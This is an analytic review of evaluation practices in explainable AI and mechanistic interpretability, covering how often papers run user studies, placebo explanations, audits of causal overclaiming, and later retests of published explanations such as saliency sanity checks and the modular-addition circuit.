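Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian for three months on their searches, and they published the exact queries. They proceeded as follows:

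1. They searched the Scopus database for titles and abstracts that contain "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding reviews and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers.
2. They kept the papers whose title or abstract also contains "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253.
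3. Three people assessed each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, such as overviews of the field and philosophical arguments, which left 237.
4. They checked whether each paper had tested its explanations on people. In 128 papers the authors had done so, and in 109 they had not.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

The study counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human evaluation without anyone reading them, because their titles and abstracts did not match the search terms. Those terms do not include "user study", the usual name for such a test, or "participants". An abstract that says "in a user study with 60 participants, our explanations helped" would therefore not match. The search would also miss a paper that describes its user study only in the main text. The 0.7% is therefore a lower bound, and how far it falls below the true share depends on the recall of the second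 search.

Other researchers have found more user studies than this, often in a smaller literature.

| Review | Where it looked | Period | Papers with user studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus, through words in titles and abstracts | About a decade | 128 |
| Peters and Carman | Scopus, Web of Science and arXiv | 2012 to July 2022 | 220 |
| Rong and colleagues | Nine conferences | Five years | 97 |
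| *How explainable AI affects human performance* | Studies of saliency maps only | 2016 to 2024 | 52 |
| Pičulin and colleagues | XAI papers featuring user studies | Published in 2025 | 607 |

The closest comparison is *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023). Peters and Carman also searched Scopus, using similar terms for explainable AI. But they only required a paper to mention users, developers or an audience somewhere in the fields they searched, and then sorted 1,988 papers by hand. They found 206 user studies, and another 14 by following citations, even though they stopped in 2022 and dropped studies with five or fewer participants. Most of these 220 studies are probably among the 18,254 papers. If so, the second search by Suh and colleagues missed a large share of these studies.

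Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) included "user study" and "participant" among their search terms for *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and found 97 papers at nine conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps, which are one type of explanation.

The largest collection is the 607 papers that Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed for *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. Their paper appeared within three months of Suh and colleagues' paper, so publication dates explain little of the gap between 607 and 128. If all 607 papers were among the 18,254, the share with a user study would be at least 3.3%. Some may not be among them, since a paper can report a user study of explanations without using a phrase like "explainable AI" in its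 abstract.

The two conference surveys support the same conclusion. They found user studies in 22% of 312 older papers and 11% of 617 newer ones, or about 69 and 68 papers. The periods don't overlap, so these are roughly 137 different papers from a modest number of conferences. That is already more than 128, although some of them would not have matched the first search. People or a language model examined each paper, so a user study could count even if it wasn't in the abstract.

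### Could the true share be ten times higher?

Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search missed papers and their count was too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of XAI papers would have tested their explanations on people.

Let u be the share of the 18,001 unread papers that contain a human evaluation. The true share for all the papers is then

(128 + 18,001u) / 18,254.

The published figure assumes that u is zero. The true share would be 2.7% if u were 2%, and 10.6% if u were 10%. It stays under the supposed ceiling of 7% only if u is less than about 6.4%. Suh and colleagues didn't measure u, so the factor of ten is an illustration and doesn't limit how large the error could be. The conference figures of 11% and 22% are about 16 and 31 times the published 0.7%.

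User studies are probably rarer in this set than at those conferences. The set contains many applied papers, whose authors often use a ready-made method and don't evaluate the explanations. The search for "transparent" close to "AI" may also have brought in policy papers that present no explanation to test. Suh and colleagues tried to allow for off-topic papers by assuming they were as common in the whole set as among the 253, which barely changes the result. But papers that mention user evaluation in the abstract are more likely to be about an explanation method, so this correction is probably too small.

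The true share seems more likely to be several per cent than 0.7%. Reading a random 300 of the 18,001 papers would largely settle the question. If 15 of them contained a human evaluation, the estimate for the whole set would be about 5.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 9%.

The defence does hold on the broader point that papers don't normally test explanations on people. Even if the correct figure were 22%, nearly four in five papers would have no user study, and no plausible correction would raise the figure enough to change that conclusion.

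### Why 54% answers a different question

Suh and colleagues assessed 237 papers that they describe as claiming to be explainable to humans. They report that 128 of these, or 54%, included a human evaluation, though they give the figure as 56% later in the paper. They conclude that nearly half of such papers never test the claim.

However, the second search looked for words about testing. A paper that claims doctors will understand its heat maps, but uses none of those words, would be among the 18,001 left unread. Of the papers whose title or abstract has a phrase like "human evaluation" or "user feedback", 54% contain a test on people. Choosing papers by such phrases makes tests more common among them, so the figure can't be applied to XAI papers in general.

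Some authors in the other 46% had used human feedback to train a model, or had compared its explanations with labels that people had made earlier. An abstract can mention either accurately without implying a user study. Others had argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test, which is the kind of case Suh and colleagues have in mind. It would therefore be wrong to read the 46% as papers that promised a user study and didn't run one.

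Suh and colleagues write that for every 1,000 XAI papers that don't explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight provide empirical validation. But all 128 validated papers came from the group that did mention humans, and nobody counted the validated papers in the other group. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory article restates this as a claim about "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", of which fewer than a dozen provide validation. It also says that the team "reviewed" more than 18,000 papers, and gives the number of validated papers as 126 rather than 128.

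### Participants and questions

In all these totals, a paper with a poor user study counts as much as one with a good study. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Several relied on two or three domain experts. Many recruited students, even when the explanations were meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists, and many did not say whether the participants knew the authors.

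Suh and colleagues also criticise the questions. In many of the studies, researchers simply asked people whether they found an output explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that was clearly worse because of grammatical errors or faulty logic. A method seems unlikely to fail the second kind of test.

Asking people whether they understand is also a weak test because it is more likely to produce a favourable result than testing their understanding with a task. Rong and colleagues reviewed studies that measured subjective understanding with questionnaires and objective understanding with tasks such as predicting the model's output. Across these studies, explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding but mixed effects on objective understanding. Baer and colleagues found a similar gap in their heat-map experiment.

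A small study can miss a real effect. Suppose half of the people without an explanation notice a model's error, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the conventional 5% significance threshold. If the explanation raises the share to 60%, they need about 385 people in each group. With 20 people in each group, they would have that chance only if the explanation raised the share to nearly 90%. This calculation is called a power analysis.

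Peters and Carman found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis. Of all 220 papers, 194 (88%) gave no reason for their number of participants, even though Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies. The 26 that gave a reason tended to have larger samples, although the correlation was weak.

They also found that 150 papers (68%) drew at least one conclusion about people or users as a whole, and 127 of those papers had not justified their sample size. A single broad sentence was enough for a paper to be counted, even if its wording was careful elsewhere. For example, "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations" counted as a generalisation, while the same sentence about "participants" in the past tense would not have. The 68% therefore partly reflects writing style,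 and some of these authors would presumably accept the narrower wording if a reviewer suggested it.

Peters and Carman reason that papers with broad claims should have larger samples if those claims are well grounded. Among the quantitative studies, they found no statistically significant difference in sample size (p = 0.061). But the estimated correlation was 0.17, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.34, so a modest link was quite possible. The difference became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). These mixed results make this part of their argument weaker than the rest.

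The choice of participants is a more serious problem than sample size, since a large sample doesn't help if it consists of the wrong people. In 152 of the 220 papers, the intended users were only lay people, whom authors typically recruited through crowdsourcing websites. In 107 of these papers, Peters and Carman found no sign that participants were asked about their technical background, which earlier research had shown to affect how people respond to explanations. Only 23 papers (about 10%) were aimed at domain experts such as clinicians and lawyers, either alone or alongside technical experts.

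Pičulin and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a larger collection of studies. They report that most of the user studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings had little in common with real use. In a summary for lay readers, they call current user studies "poorly designed, hard to reproduce".

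### Placebo explanations

Many researchers compare an explanation with no explanation at all, a baseline that may be too easy to beat. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied than no explanation would. If that's right, higher satisfaction in the group with explanations is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

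A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. If people do as well with the placebo as with the real explanation, the content of the real one did not help them.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested feature attribution explanations on 796 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers trained models to predict the price of Airbnb listings from features such as the number of bedrooms and the review scores, using New York listings for some models and Los Angeles listings for others. They then tested all the models on New York listings, and the Los Angeles models did worse.

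Each participant saw ten pairs of explanations, one for a New York model and one for a Los Angeles model, and had to say which model would be more accurate in the real world. Every explanation was a bar chart of the features that supposedly mattered most. The bars came from one of four sources, and each participant saw only one kind:

- SHAP, the attribution method based on game theory.
- Ridge regression, a simple linear model that people can in principle read directly from its weights.
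- Lasso regression, a similar model that tends to set some weights to zero.
- Random numbers, which served as the placebo.

The researchers used a "dense" version of the data with 19 numerical features and a "sparse" version with eight more features, most of them categorical. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Source of the bars | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
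| Random (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Without the placebo group, the explanations would naturally have been compared with guessing, which is right 50% of the time. SHAP on the sparse data would have appeared to improve choices by 19.5 percentage points, but the improvement over the placebo was 9.3 points. Lasso on the sparse data would have appeared slightly helpful, but people did about six points better with the placebo's random bars. With ridge regression, they did 13.5 points worse than with the placebo.

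People chose correctly 60% of the time from random bars, possibly because the screen also showed the error of each model's prediction for the listing. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants who could not interpret the bars picked the model with the lower error, despite instructions not to rely on it. Doing so gives the right answer for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which matches the placebo results almost exactly. The researchers did not test this explanation and say that confirming it would take another experiment.

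On the dense data, all three real explanations beat the placebo by only three to six points. With about 100 people per cell of the table, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Dinu and colleagues also found no statistical evidence that showing fewer features helped, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand. The listing a participant saw mattered more than almost anything else in their analysis.

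The experiment is good evidence that the usefulness of an explanation method depends on the data, and that a comparison with guessing can greatly exaggerate that usefulness. SHAP clearly helped on the sparse data, so the experiment doesn't show that it is useless. No group saw the models' errors without any bars, so we can't tell whether random bars distracted people or had no effect. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether a novice can pick the more accurate of two models from ranked features.

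Another demanding baseline is help that doesn't explain the model. An article on AIhub describes a method that shows people how well a submitted paper matches a potential reviewer by highlighting similar phrases in the paper and the reviewer's profile. In a user study, this helped people make better matches than either a model explanation or no explanation did.

### Does every explanation need a user study?

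Suh and colleagues argue that explanations should be tested on people, with one exception. They compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender can't know that it worked until someone confirms having received and understood it. Without this confirmation, they argue, "explainable" AI is no different from any other AI. They also compare explainable AI to medicine, where a company must run clinical trials even if it has good biological reasons to think that a drug works. Pičulin and colleagues also argue for testing on people. They reason that explainable AI is supposed to meet the needs of society, so only studies with people can show its value, and they want researchers to rely less on functional metrics.

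Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive than other experiments. Some also object that people are biased and that a representative sample is hard to find. Suh and colleagues reply that researchers use standard datasets to measure a model's accuracy even though these have the same faults. This is a fair answer to the complaint about bias, but it doesn't address the expense. Thousands of papers can reuse a dataset once someone has paid for it, while a new explanation method usually needs new participants.

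A more fundamental objection to user studies is that people can't judge some of the things that matter about an explanation. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) accepts that user studies are indispensable for judging whether explanations are informative, acceptable and usable, but argues that how a system generates an explanation, as opposed to how it presents one, needs its own, mostly algorithmic validation. For example, participants can report whether a heat map is easy to read, but not whether it is faithful to the model. The paper also argues that rushing into user studies without clear guidelines has produced confusing results that are hard to compare.

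User studies can be irrelevant to claims about a network's internal workings. If a paper says that a certain attention head moves a name from one part of a sentence to another, people's reactions to the diagram are not evidence for or against the claim. Even Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly exempt research of this kind from their criticism.

Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries or to understand how a system works, because experts in the subject can check the results directly. They suppose that such papers are a small minority. That may be true of their Scopus papers, since the search required phrases like "explainable AI", but it is doubtful for papers at recent machine learning conferences. In the survey of 617 papers, 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and 31% were about concept-based explanations, including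 sparse autoencoders, with some overlap. Many of the papers without a user study may therefore not have needed one.

The exemption does not cover claims that are partly about people. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders, for example, often call the features interpretable, meaning that a person can read the texts that activate a feature and recognise what they have in common. People who have not seen the researchers' label for the feature could test that claim. Engineers could likewise test the claim that a circuit diagram will help them find faults.

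*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on work by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author, takes a position between the two camps. It criticises researchers for designing explanations without much thought about how people will use them, and then testing them against every general criterion they can think of. It argues that anyone who proposes a new method should name a task that the method improves and describe how people would use the explanation for it.

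Naming the task an explanation is meant to help with would also make it harder to run a poor user study. Researchers who claim only that their model is "explainable" can test the claim by asking three colleagues whether they agree. If a method is meant to help radiologists catch a model's mistakes, the participants should be radiologists, the outcome should be the mistakes they catch, and the comparison group should have whatever help radiologists have now.

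## How often causal wording matches the evidence

A claim about a network's internal workings should be tested by intervening on the network more than by a user study, and it should go no further than the intervention supports. Two audits from 2026 checked whether mechanistic interpretability papers meet this standard. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of individual claims with the methods behind them. Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that connect the method to the claim.

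### Scoring a claim against its method

Joshi and colleagues took their 186 claims from 50 papers written between 2021 and 2026. The main coder, the language model Claude Opus 4.5, read each paper, copied out its claims and rated each claim twice on Pearl's causal ladder, where 1 is association, 2 is intervention and 3 is counterfactual. One rating is the level of evidence the method can provide, and the other is the level the wording implies. A codebook lists typical methods and expressions for each level.

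| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probes, attention maps, noting which sparse autoencoder features are active | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Ablation, patching, steering, editing weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 | Necessity tests, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

The score for each claim is

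gap = max(0, wording level − method level).

Suppose researchers train a probe on one layer of a network and report 85% accuracy. A probe only observes the network, so the method is at level 1. If they conclude that "the model encodes X", the wording is at level 3 and the gap is 2. If they conclude that X is decodable from the layer, the wording is also at level 1 and the gap is 0.

Suppose researchers patch an attention head and recover 80% of a behaviour. Patching is at level 2. Calling the head part of "the circuit" for that behaviour is level 3 wording, because "the" implies there is no other circuit. The gap is therefore 1. Writing that the patch is sufficient to restore most of the behaviour would leave no gap.

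### More than half of the claims had a gap

Of the 185 claims with a method to score, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one level for 76 claims (41.1%) and two levels for 23 (12.4%). The wording of the other 86 did not exceed their evidence. One more claim came from conceptual analysis and had no method to score.

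The rate varied with the type of paper. The table gives the average of the rates for individual papers.

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating stored knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied | 7 | 35% |

Circuit papers have the highest rate even though their authors routinely intervene on the network. They tend to use verbs such as "performs" or "moves" for components, and to write "the circuit". Applied papers usually report how well a system works and have less need for such words. Joshi and colleagues praise the wording of one paper on probes that monitor a deployed model, which says that some probes "fail to generalise". Most of these groups are too small to rank reliably.

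The rate was about the same for claims from abstracts (53.3% of 135) as for claims from the rest of the papers (52.9% of 51). Joshi and colleagues infer that the strong wording is a habit of the field and not a result of short abstracts. That is plausible, but with only 51 claims in one group, the comparison could have missed a true difference of about 15 percentage points in either direction.

### Most claims rested on an intervention

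A less prominent figure is a better measure of how often researchers test their claims. In a table about the coder's confidence, Joshi and colleagues list 150 claims with a method at level 2 (intervention) and 36 with a method at level 1 (observation alone). These counts are approximate because their total of 186 includes the claim without a method. About four in five claims therefore rested on an intervention, while about one in five had what Lan and colleagues call a common pitfall in the field, relying on correlations without any intervention.

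The 81% is the share of claims supported by an intervention, regardless of the experiment's quality. A steering demonstration on a handful of prompts counts as much as a patching experiment with careful controls. Some of these interventions may not have been fair tests of the claims they were used to support.

The figure also depends on the coder. When seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, relabelled the claims with a fixed prompt, their average method levels ranged from 1.62 to 1.78. If they put no methods at level 3, as in the main coding, these averages mean that they found an intervention behind 62% to 78% of the claims. The main coder's count may be too low, because it overlooked ablations in two of the claims that people checked.

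The choice of papers also affects the figure, since the sample was not random. Almost a third of the papers are about circuit discovery, which depends on interventions. The sample also leaves out papers from 2016 to 2019, when *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) says research on probes flourished. A similar audit of papers from those years would probably find far fewer interventions.

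A two-level gap requires an observational method and third-level wording, so all 23 claims with that gap belong to the group of about 36. The published totals don't show how many of the other 13 or so had a one-level gap, so the table gives ranges.

| Evidence | Wording within the evidence | Wording above the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only (about 36 claims) | 0 to 13 | 23 to 36 |
| Intervention (about 150 claims) | 73 to 86 | 63 to 76 |

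At least 64% of the claims based on observation overstated their evidence, compared with 42% to 51% of those based on an intervention. Most of the overstated claims were still based on an intervention, because such claims were more common.

### What does "encodes" mean?

No claim in the main coding had a level 3 method, so any claim with level 3 wording counted as a gap, however good the experiment was. Between 86 and 99 of the 185 claims had such wording. The 53.5% therefore largely reflects how often authors use expressions like "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit", and whether it reveals a problem depends on what those expressions mean.

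Joshi and colleagues assign "encodes" to different levels in different places. Their codebook puts it at level 3. When they discuss a probe used to claim that a model "encodes" a concept, they suggest that an intervention, which is level 2 evidence, would resolve the gap. Their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only association, which is level 1. The probe with 85% accuracy would have a gap of 2, 1 or 0 depending on which passage a coder followed.

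They also acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". This usage might mislead a policymaker, though not a specialist who reads it that way.

As a check, Joshi and colleagues recoded the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb as having no gap, which lowers the overall rate to 47.0%. The correction is fairly mild, since at least 74 claims with third-level wording still count as overstated.

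*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a patch can answer a counterfactual about an activation, which is also an objection to the codebook placing patching at level 2. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar view of networks. It treats the input as the only outside condition, and every activation and output score follows from it.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, likewise describes patching as a counterfactual intervention and neural networks as complete causal graphs. Mueller also co-authored the audit that places patching a level lower. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) takes the stricter view that such interventions mostly belong to the second level and often don't produce true counterfactuals. This view makes most sense for generated text, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly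 at random, and a counterfactual version of its answer would need the same random draws. Most patching experiments measure the scores for a single next word, which are computed without random draws.

Patching therefore seems able to support a counterfactual claim about a single prompt. But this would justify only some of the claims with a one-level gap, because the codebook's third level also includes claims that a mechanism is unique or necessary in general. Those claims can be false even if every patching result is correct.

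A layer can contribute to a model's answer without being necessary for it, as McGrath and colleagues showed in the experiment that found the hydra effect. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer at a time. They then compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with how much the answer suffered when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. This happened because later layers changed their outputs in ways that offset the loss.

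Circuits can also leave out earlier causes. Mueller borrows an example about a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks, and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a network component can affect an intermediate step without changing the final output.

Mueller found such a case in a published circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next number in a sequence, but nothing that explained how that feature became active. The original search had kept only components that changed the final answer. Mueller then searched for components that affect this feature and found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The interventions behind the original circuit may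 all have been sound, but "the circuit" left out how the model recognises a sequence.

### How much the coders matter

The seven models that relabelled the claims disagreed widely about how many were overstated.

| Model | Claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |

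The average is 51%, close to the main figure, but the range is wider than that figure's 95% interval. All seven models gave the same answer on whether a claim had a gap in only 48% of cases. Agreement was lower on wording (alpha 0.56) than on methods (0.66). Better models might not help much if the disagreement arises because "encodes" has no agreed meaning.

The coders also disregarded hedges such as "may". This probably had a small direct effect, since the main coder noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 overstated claims. More authors may have qualified their claims elsewhere in their papers. If authors refer to "the circuit" in the abstract but acknowledge in the discussion section that others may exist, the claim in the abstract is still coded as having a gap.

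Joshi and colleagues are right to warn against treating the rate as a measure of unreliable findings. One paper they used to calibrate the coders describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a network had learned. Under the codebook, its claims are one or two levels above its evidence, but several groups have independently replicated its findings. The main coder also recorded whether later work had replicated each paper, but the code for comparing replication with wording is commented out. The audit therefore doesn't show whether overstated claims are replicated less often than others.

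Authors in other fields also use causal language freely. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, cites two reviews of other fields. One found causal language in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition, and the other found it in 60% of social work studies whose designs did not justify firm causal conclusions. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 60 long-term studies that *The BMJ* published in 2018. Of these, 48% consistently used causal language, 20% used it inconsistently and 32% consistently avoided it.

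In the interpretability audit, at least 64% of the claims based on observation used causal language, which is at the high end of this range. The comparison is rough, because the reviews defined causal language differently and some observational studies in medicine are designed to support causal conclusions. But researchers who have a network's weights can usually run the experiment that would test a causal claim, while medical researchers often can't for practical or ethical reasons.

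### Looking for the assumptions

Lin and Liu examined a different gap, between an intervention and the causal conclusion authors draw from it. They chose ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one coder answered four questions about each. Two people then answered the same questions for 30 papers, using only abstracts and basic details.

| Question | Ten papers | Thirty abstracts | Kappa for the thirty |
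|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly | 18 to 22 implicitly | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partially, 4 not at all | 0 in a dedicated section | 0.26 |
| Does it include a falsifiability test? | 0 yes, 3 only a sensitivity analysis, 7 no | Not reported | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partially, 2 no | 19 to 26 yes | 0.43 |

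The coder recorded a causal claim as implicit if the abstract used "causal interventions" only as the name of a method. Under a looser rule, three of the eight implicit claims could have been coded as explicit. This would not have changed the main finding, because none of the ten abstracts stated the basis for a causal conclusion.

In the last row, "yes" means that a paper presented a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind it. Only two of the ten papers clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were mainly about how such scores can mislead. One was the study by Makelov and colleagues of patches that work by accident.

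The count of 19 to 26 out of 30 has the same weakness as the count of zero dedicated sections, since neither coder could see the main text. An author might report in the abstract that a circuit recovers most of the model's performance, then spend a page of the main text discussing other possible pathways, which the coders would miss.

The result also varied by research area. In the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction used a score in place of assumptions, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think work on the failures of patching has made researchers in that area more careful. Some of the seven may also be about those failures, in which case their abstracts would naturally distinguish a successful patch from an identified mechanism.

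The numbers looked less stable after further coding. One author relabelled 20 of the 30 papers and found that 16 used a score in place of assumptions, but these labels matched the settled ones on only 13 of the 20. Another person relabelled all 30 and chose "partial" much more often. Kappa between that person's labels and the settled ones was 0.25 on this question and 0.08, barely better than chance, on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts depend on the coding rules.

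### Does a missing section matter?

Machine learning papers don't normally have a section called "Identification assumptions", so finding none is weak evidence of how carefully the authors thought. The count would be zero even if every author discussed each assumption next to the experiment that relied on it. Six of the ten papers in the smaller audit partly discussed their assumptions.

A better standard of comparison comes from a field where researchers have agreed on what the assumptions are. In Mendelian randomisation, epidemiologists use genetic variants, which people inherit more or less at random, as a natural experiment. To estimate the effect of body weight on income, for example, they might compare people with different variants that influence weight. The method has three core assumptions:

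- Relevance: the variants really do affect weight.
- Independence: nothing influences both the variants and income.
- Exclusion restriction: the variants affect income only through weight.

The last of these closely resembles the assumption in activation patching that the effect doesn't run through a parallel pathway.

*Reporting and methodological quality of studies that use Mendelian randomisation* reviewed 116 articles based on UK Biobank, a large health database. Only 13% completely reported the method's three assumptions (relevance, independence and the exclusion restriction). Another 35% reported them partially or incorrectly, and 52% left out some or all of them. A review of 16 studies, *Estimating the causal effect of cardiometabolic conditions on socioeconomic and healthcare outcomes*, counted each assumption separately. Nine studies stated relevance, ten independence and 14 the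 exclusion restriction, even though reporting guidelines for the method call for all three.

Partial discussion of assumptions in six of ten interpretability papers is not remarkable next to these figures. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, and the coders agreed least on the label "partial". Still, the reviews suggest that many authors omit assumptions even when every textbook lists them, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability don't yet have an agreed list.

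Authors can also address an assumption without declaring it. Lin and Liu's main example of missing disclosure is the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for completing "John and Mary went to the store". They say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. But Makelov and colleagues' paper came out a year later, and according to McGrath and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had already described components that take over when others are ablated, which they called "backup behaviour". This is direct evidence about parallel pathways, and a reader who wanted to know whether the circuit was the only route to the answer would learn more from it than from a numbered list of untested assumptions.

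The answers about falsifiability deserve more attention than the missing sections. The count of zero out of ten makes more sense if it describes the assumptions behind the claims rather than the claims themselves, because several of these papers report patching or ablation experiments that could have contradicted their claims. If the coder was right, seven of the ten papers neither tested any of those assumptions nor examined what would happen if one were false. That would be a good reason to doubt words like "the circuit", but the finding is based on one person's reading of ten hand-picked papers.

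### How both audits can be right

In a hypothetical paper, researchers patch ten attention heads, recover 90% of a behaviour, and announce that they have found "the circuit" for it. They don't look for other pathways or mention that there might be any.

| Question | Result for this paper |
|---|---|
| Did the authors intervene on the network? | Yes |
| How far is the wording above the method? | One level |
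| Is there a section on identification assumptions? | No |
| Does a score take the place of the assumptions? | Yes |

The paper would count towards both the 81% of claims backed by an intervention and the 53.5% with overstated wording. Lin and Liu would also include it among the papers that use a score in place of assumptions. These classifications are compatible because the paper tested whether the ten heads can produce the behaviour, then claimed something stronger.

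The share of claims whose wording matches the evidence depends heavily on how strictly one reads them. In the breakdown above, between 73 and 86 of the 185 claims (39% to 46%) had an intervention and were worded no more strongly than it could support. A reader who takes "encodes" and "the circuit" as loosely as many authors seem to intend them could also accept most of the other claims that had an intervention, which would bring the share close to 80%.

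Authors can close this kind of gap between wording and evidence by changing "the circuit" to "a circuit", or by running experiments that would rule out other circuits. Changing the wording is enough if nobody needs the stronger claim. But a developer who releases a model because they have disabled "the circuit" for writing malware needs to know that the model has no other way to write it.

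## What later tests did to published explanations

Authors can intervene on a network, word their conclusion carefully and still be wrong. They choose their own prompts, metrics and comparisons, so a stricter test often has to come from someone else. Few explanations get such a test, and the results of the best-known retests differ considerably from one another.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

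By 2018, researchers had many methods for making saliency maps for image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map shows what a classifier has learned, it should change when the learned weights are removed. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output, and recomputed the maps. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and still traced the outline of the object. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change.

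The experiment was strong evidence against particular methods, but not against saliency maps in general. Passing it showed only that a method's maps depend on the model's weights. Researchers were also slow to adopt the test, and few papers in Nauta and colleagues' catalogue, which covers work up to 2020, used it.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automatic measure of interpretability as features from trained models. A good score therefore supports the claim that features are readable, but not that they reflect something the model learned. A feature that responds to a single word can score well even if the network has learned nothing, as the probes did on a random BERT. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites both experiments, along with similar results for circuits and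 causal abstraction.

In 2025, Leask and colleagues tested a different assumption, that an autoencoder's features are the model's own basic units. If they were, a larger autoencoder trained on the same activations should mostly find the same units as a smaller one. The researchers moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt the activations better. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. Some of the other features could be split further, such as one for Einstein that broke down into parts including "scientist" and "Germany".

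The list of features depends partly on the size of autoencoder the researcher picks. A single feature can still describe some texts well, and steering with it can still work. This dependence mainly weakens papers that treat one autoencoder's features as a complete list of what a model represents.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, like hours on a clock: three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers modulo 113. They concluded that it works as follows:

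1. It places the inputs a and b on a circle, at angles wa and wb, where w is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines their sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of w and adds the scores, so that a wrong answer that does well on one circle loses on the others.

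The original paper included thorough tests of this account. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

Other researchers have since found much the same structure in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. The last layer matched a combination of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with an error below 1% at both frequencies the paper lists. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the product terms from step 2 in a network that generates images of the answer. *Alternating Gradient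 Flows* (2025) cites work that observed similar features in large language models doing arithmetic.

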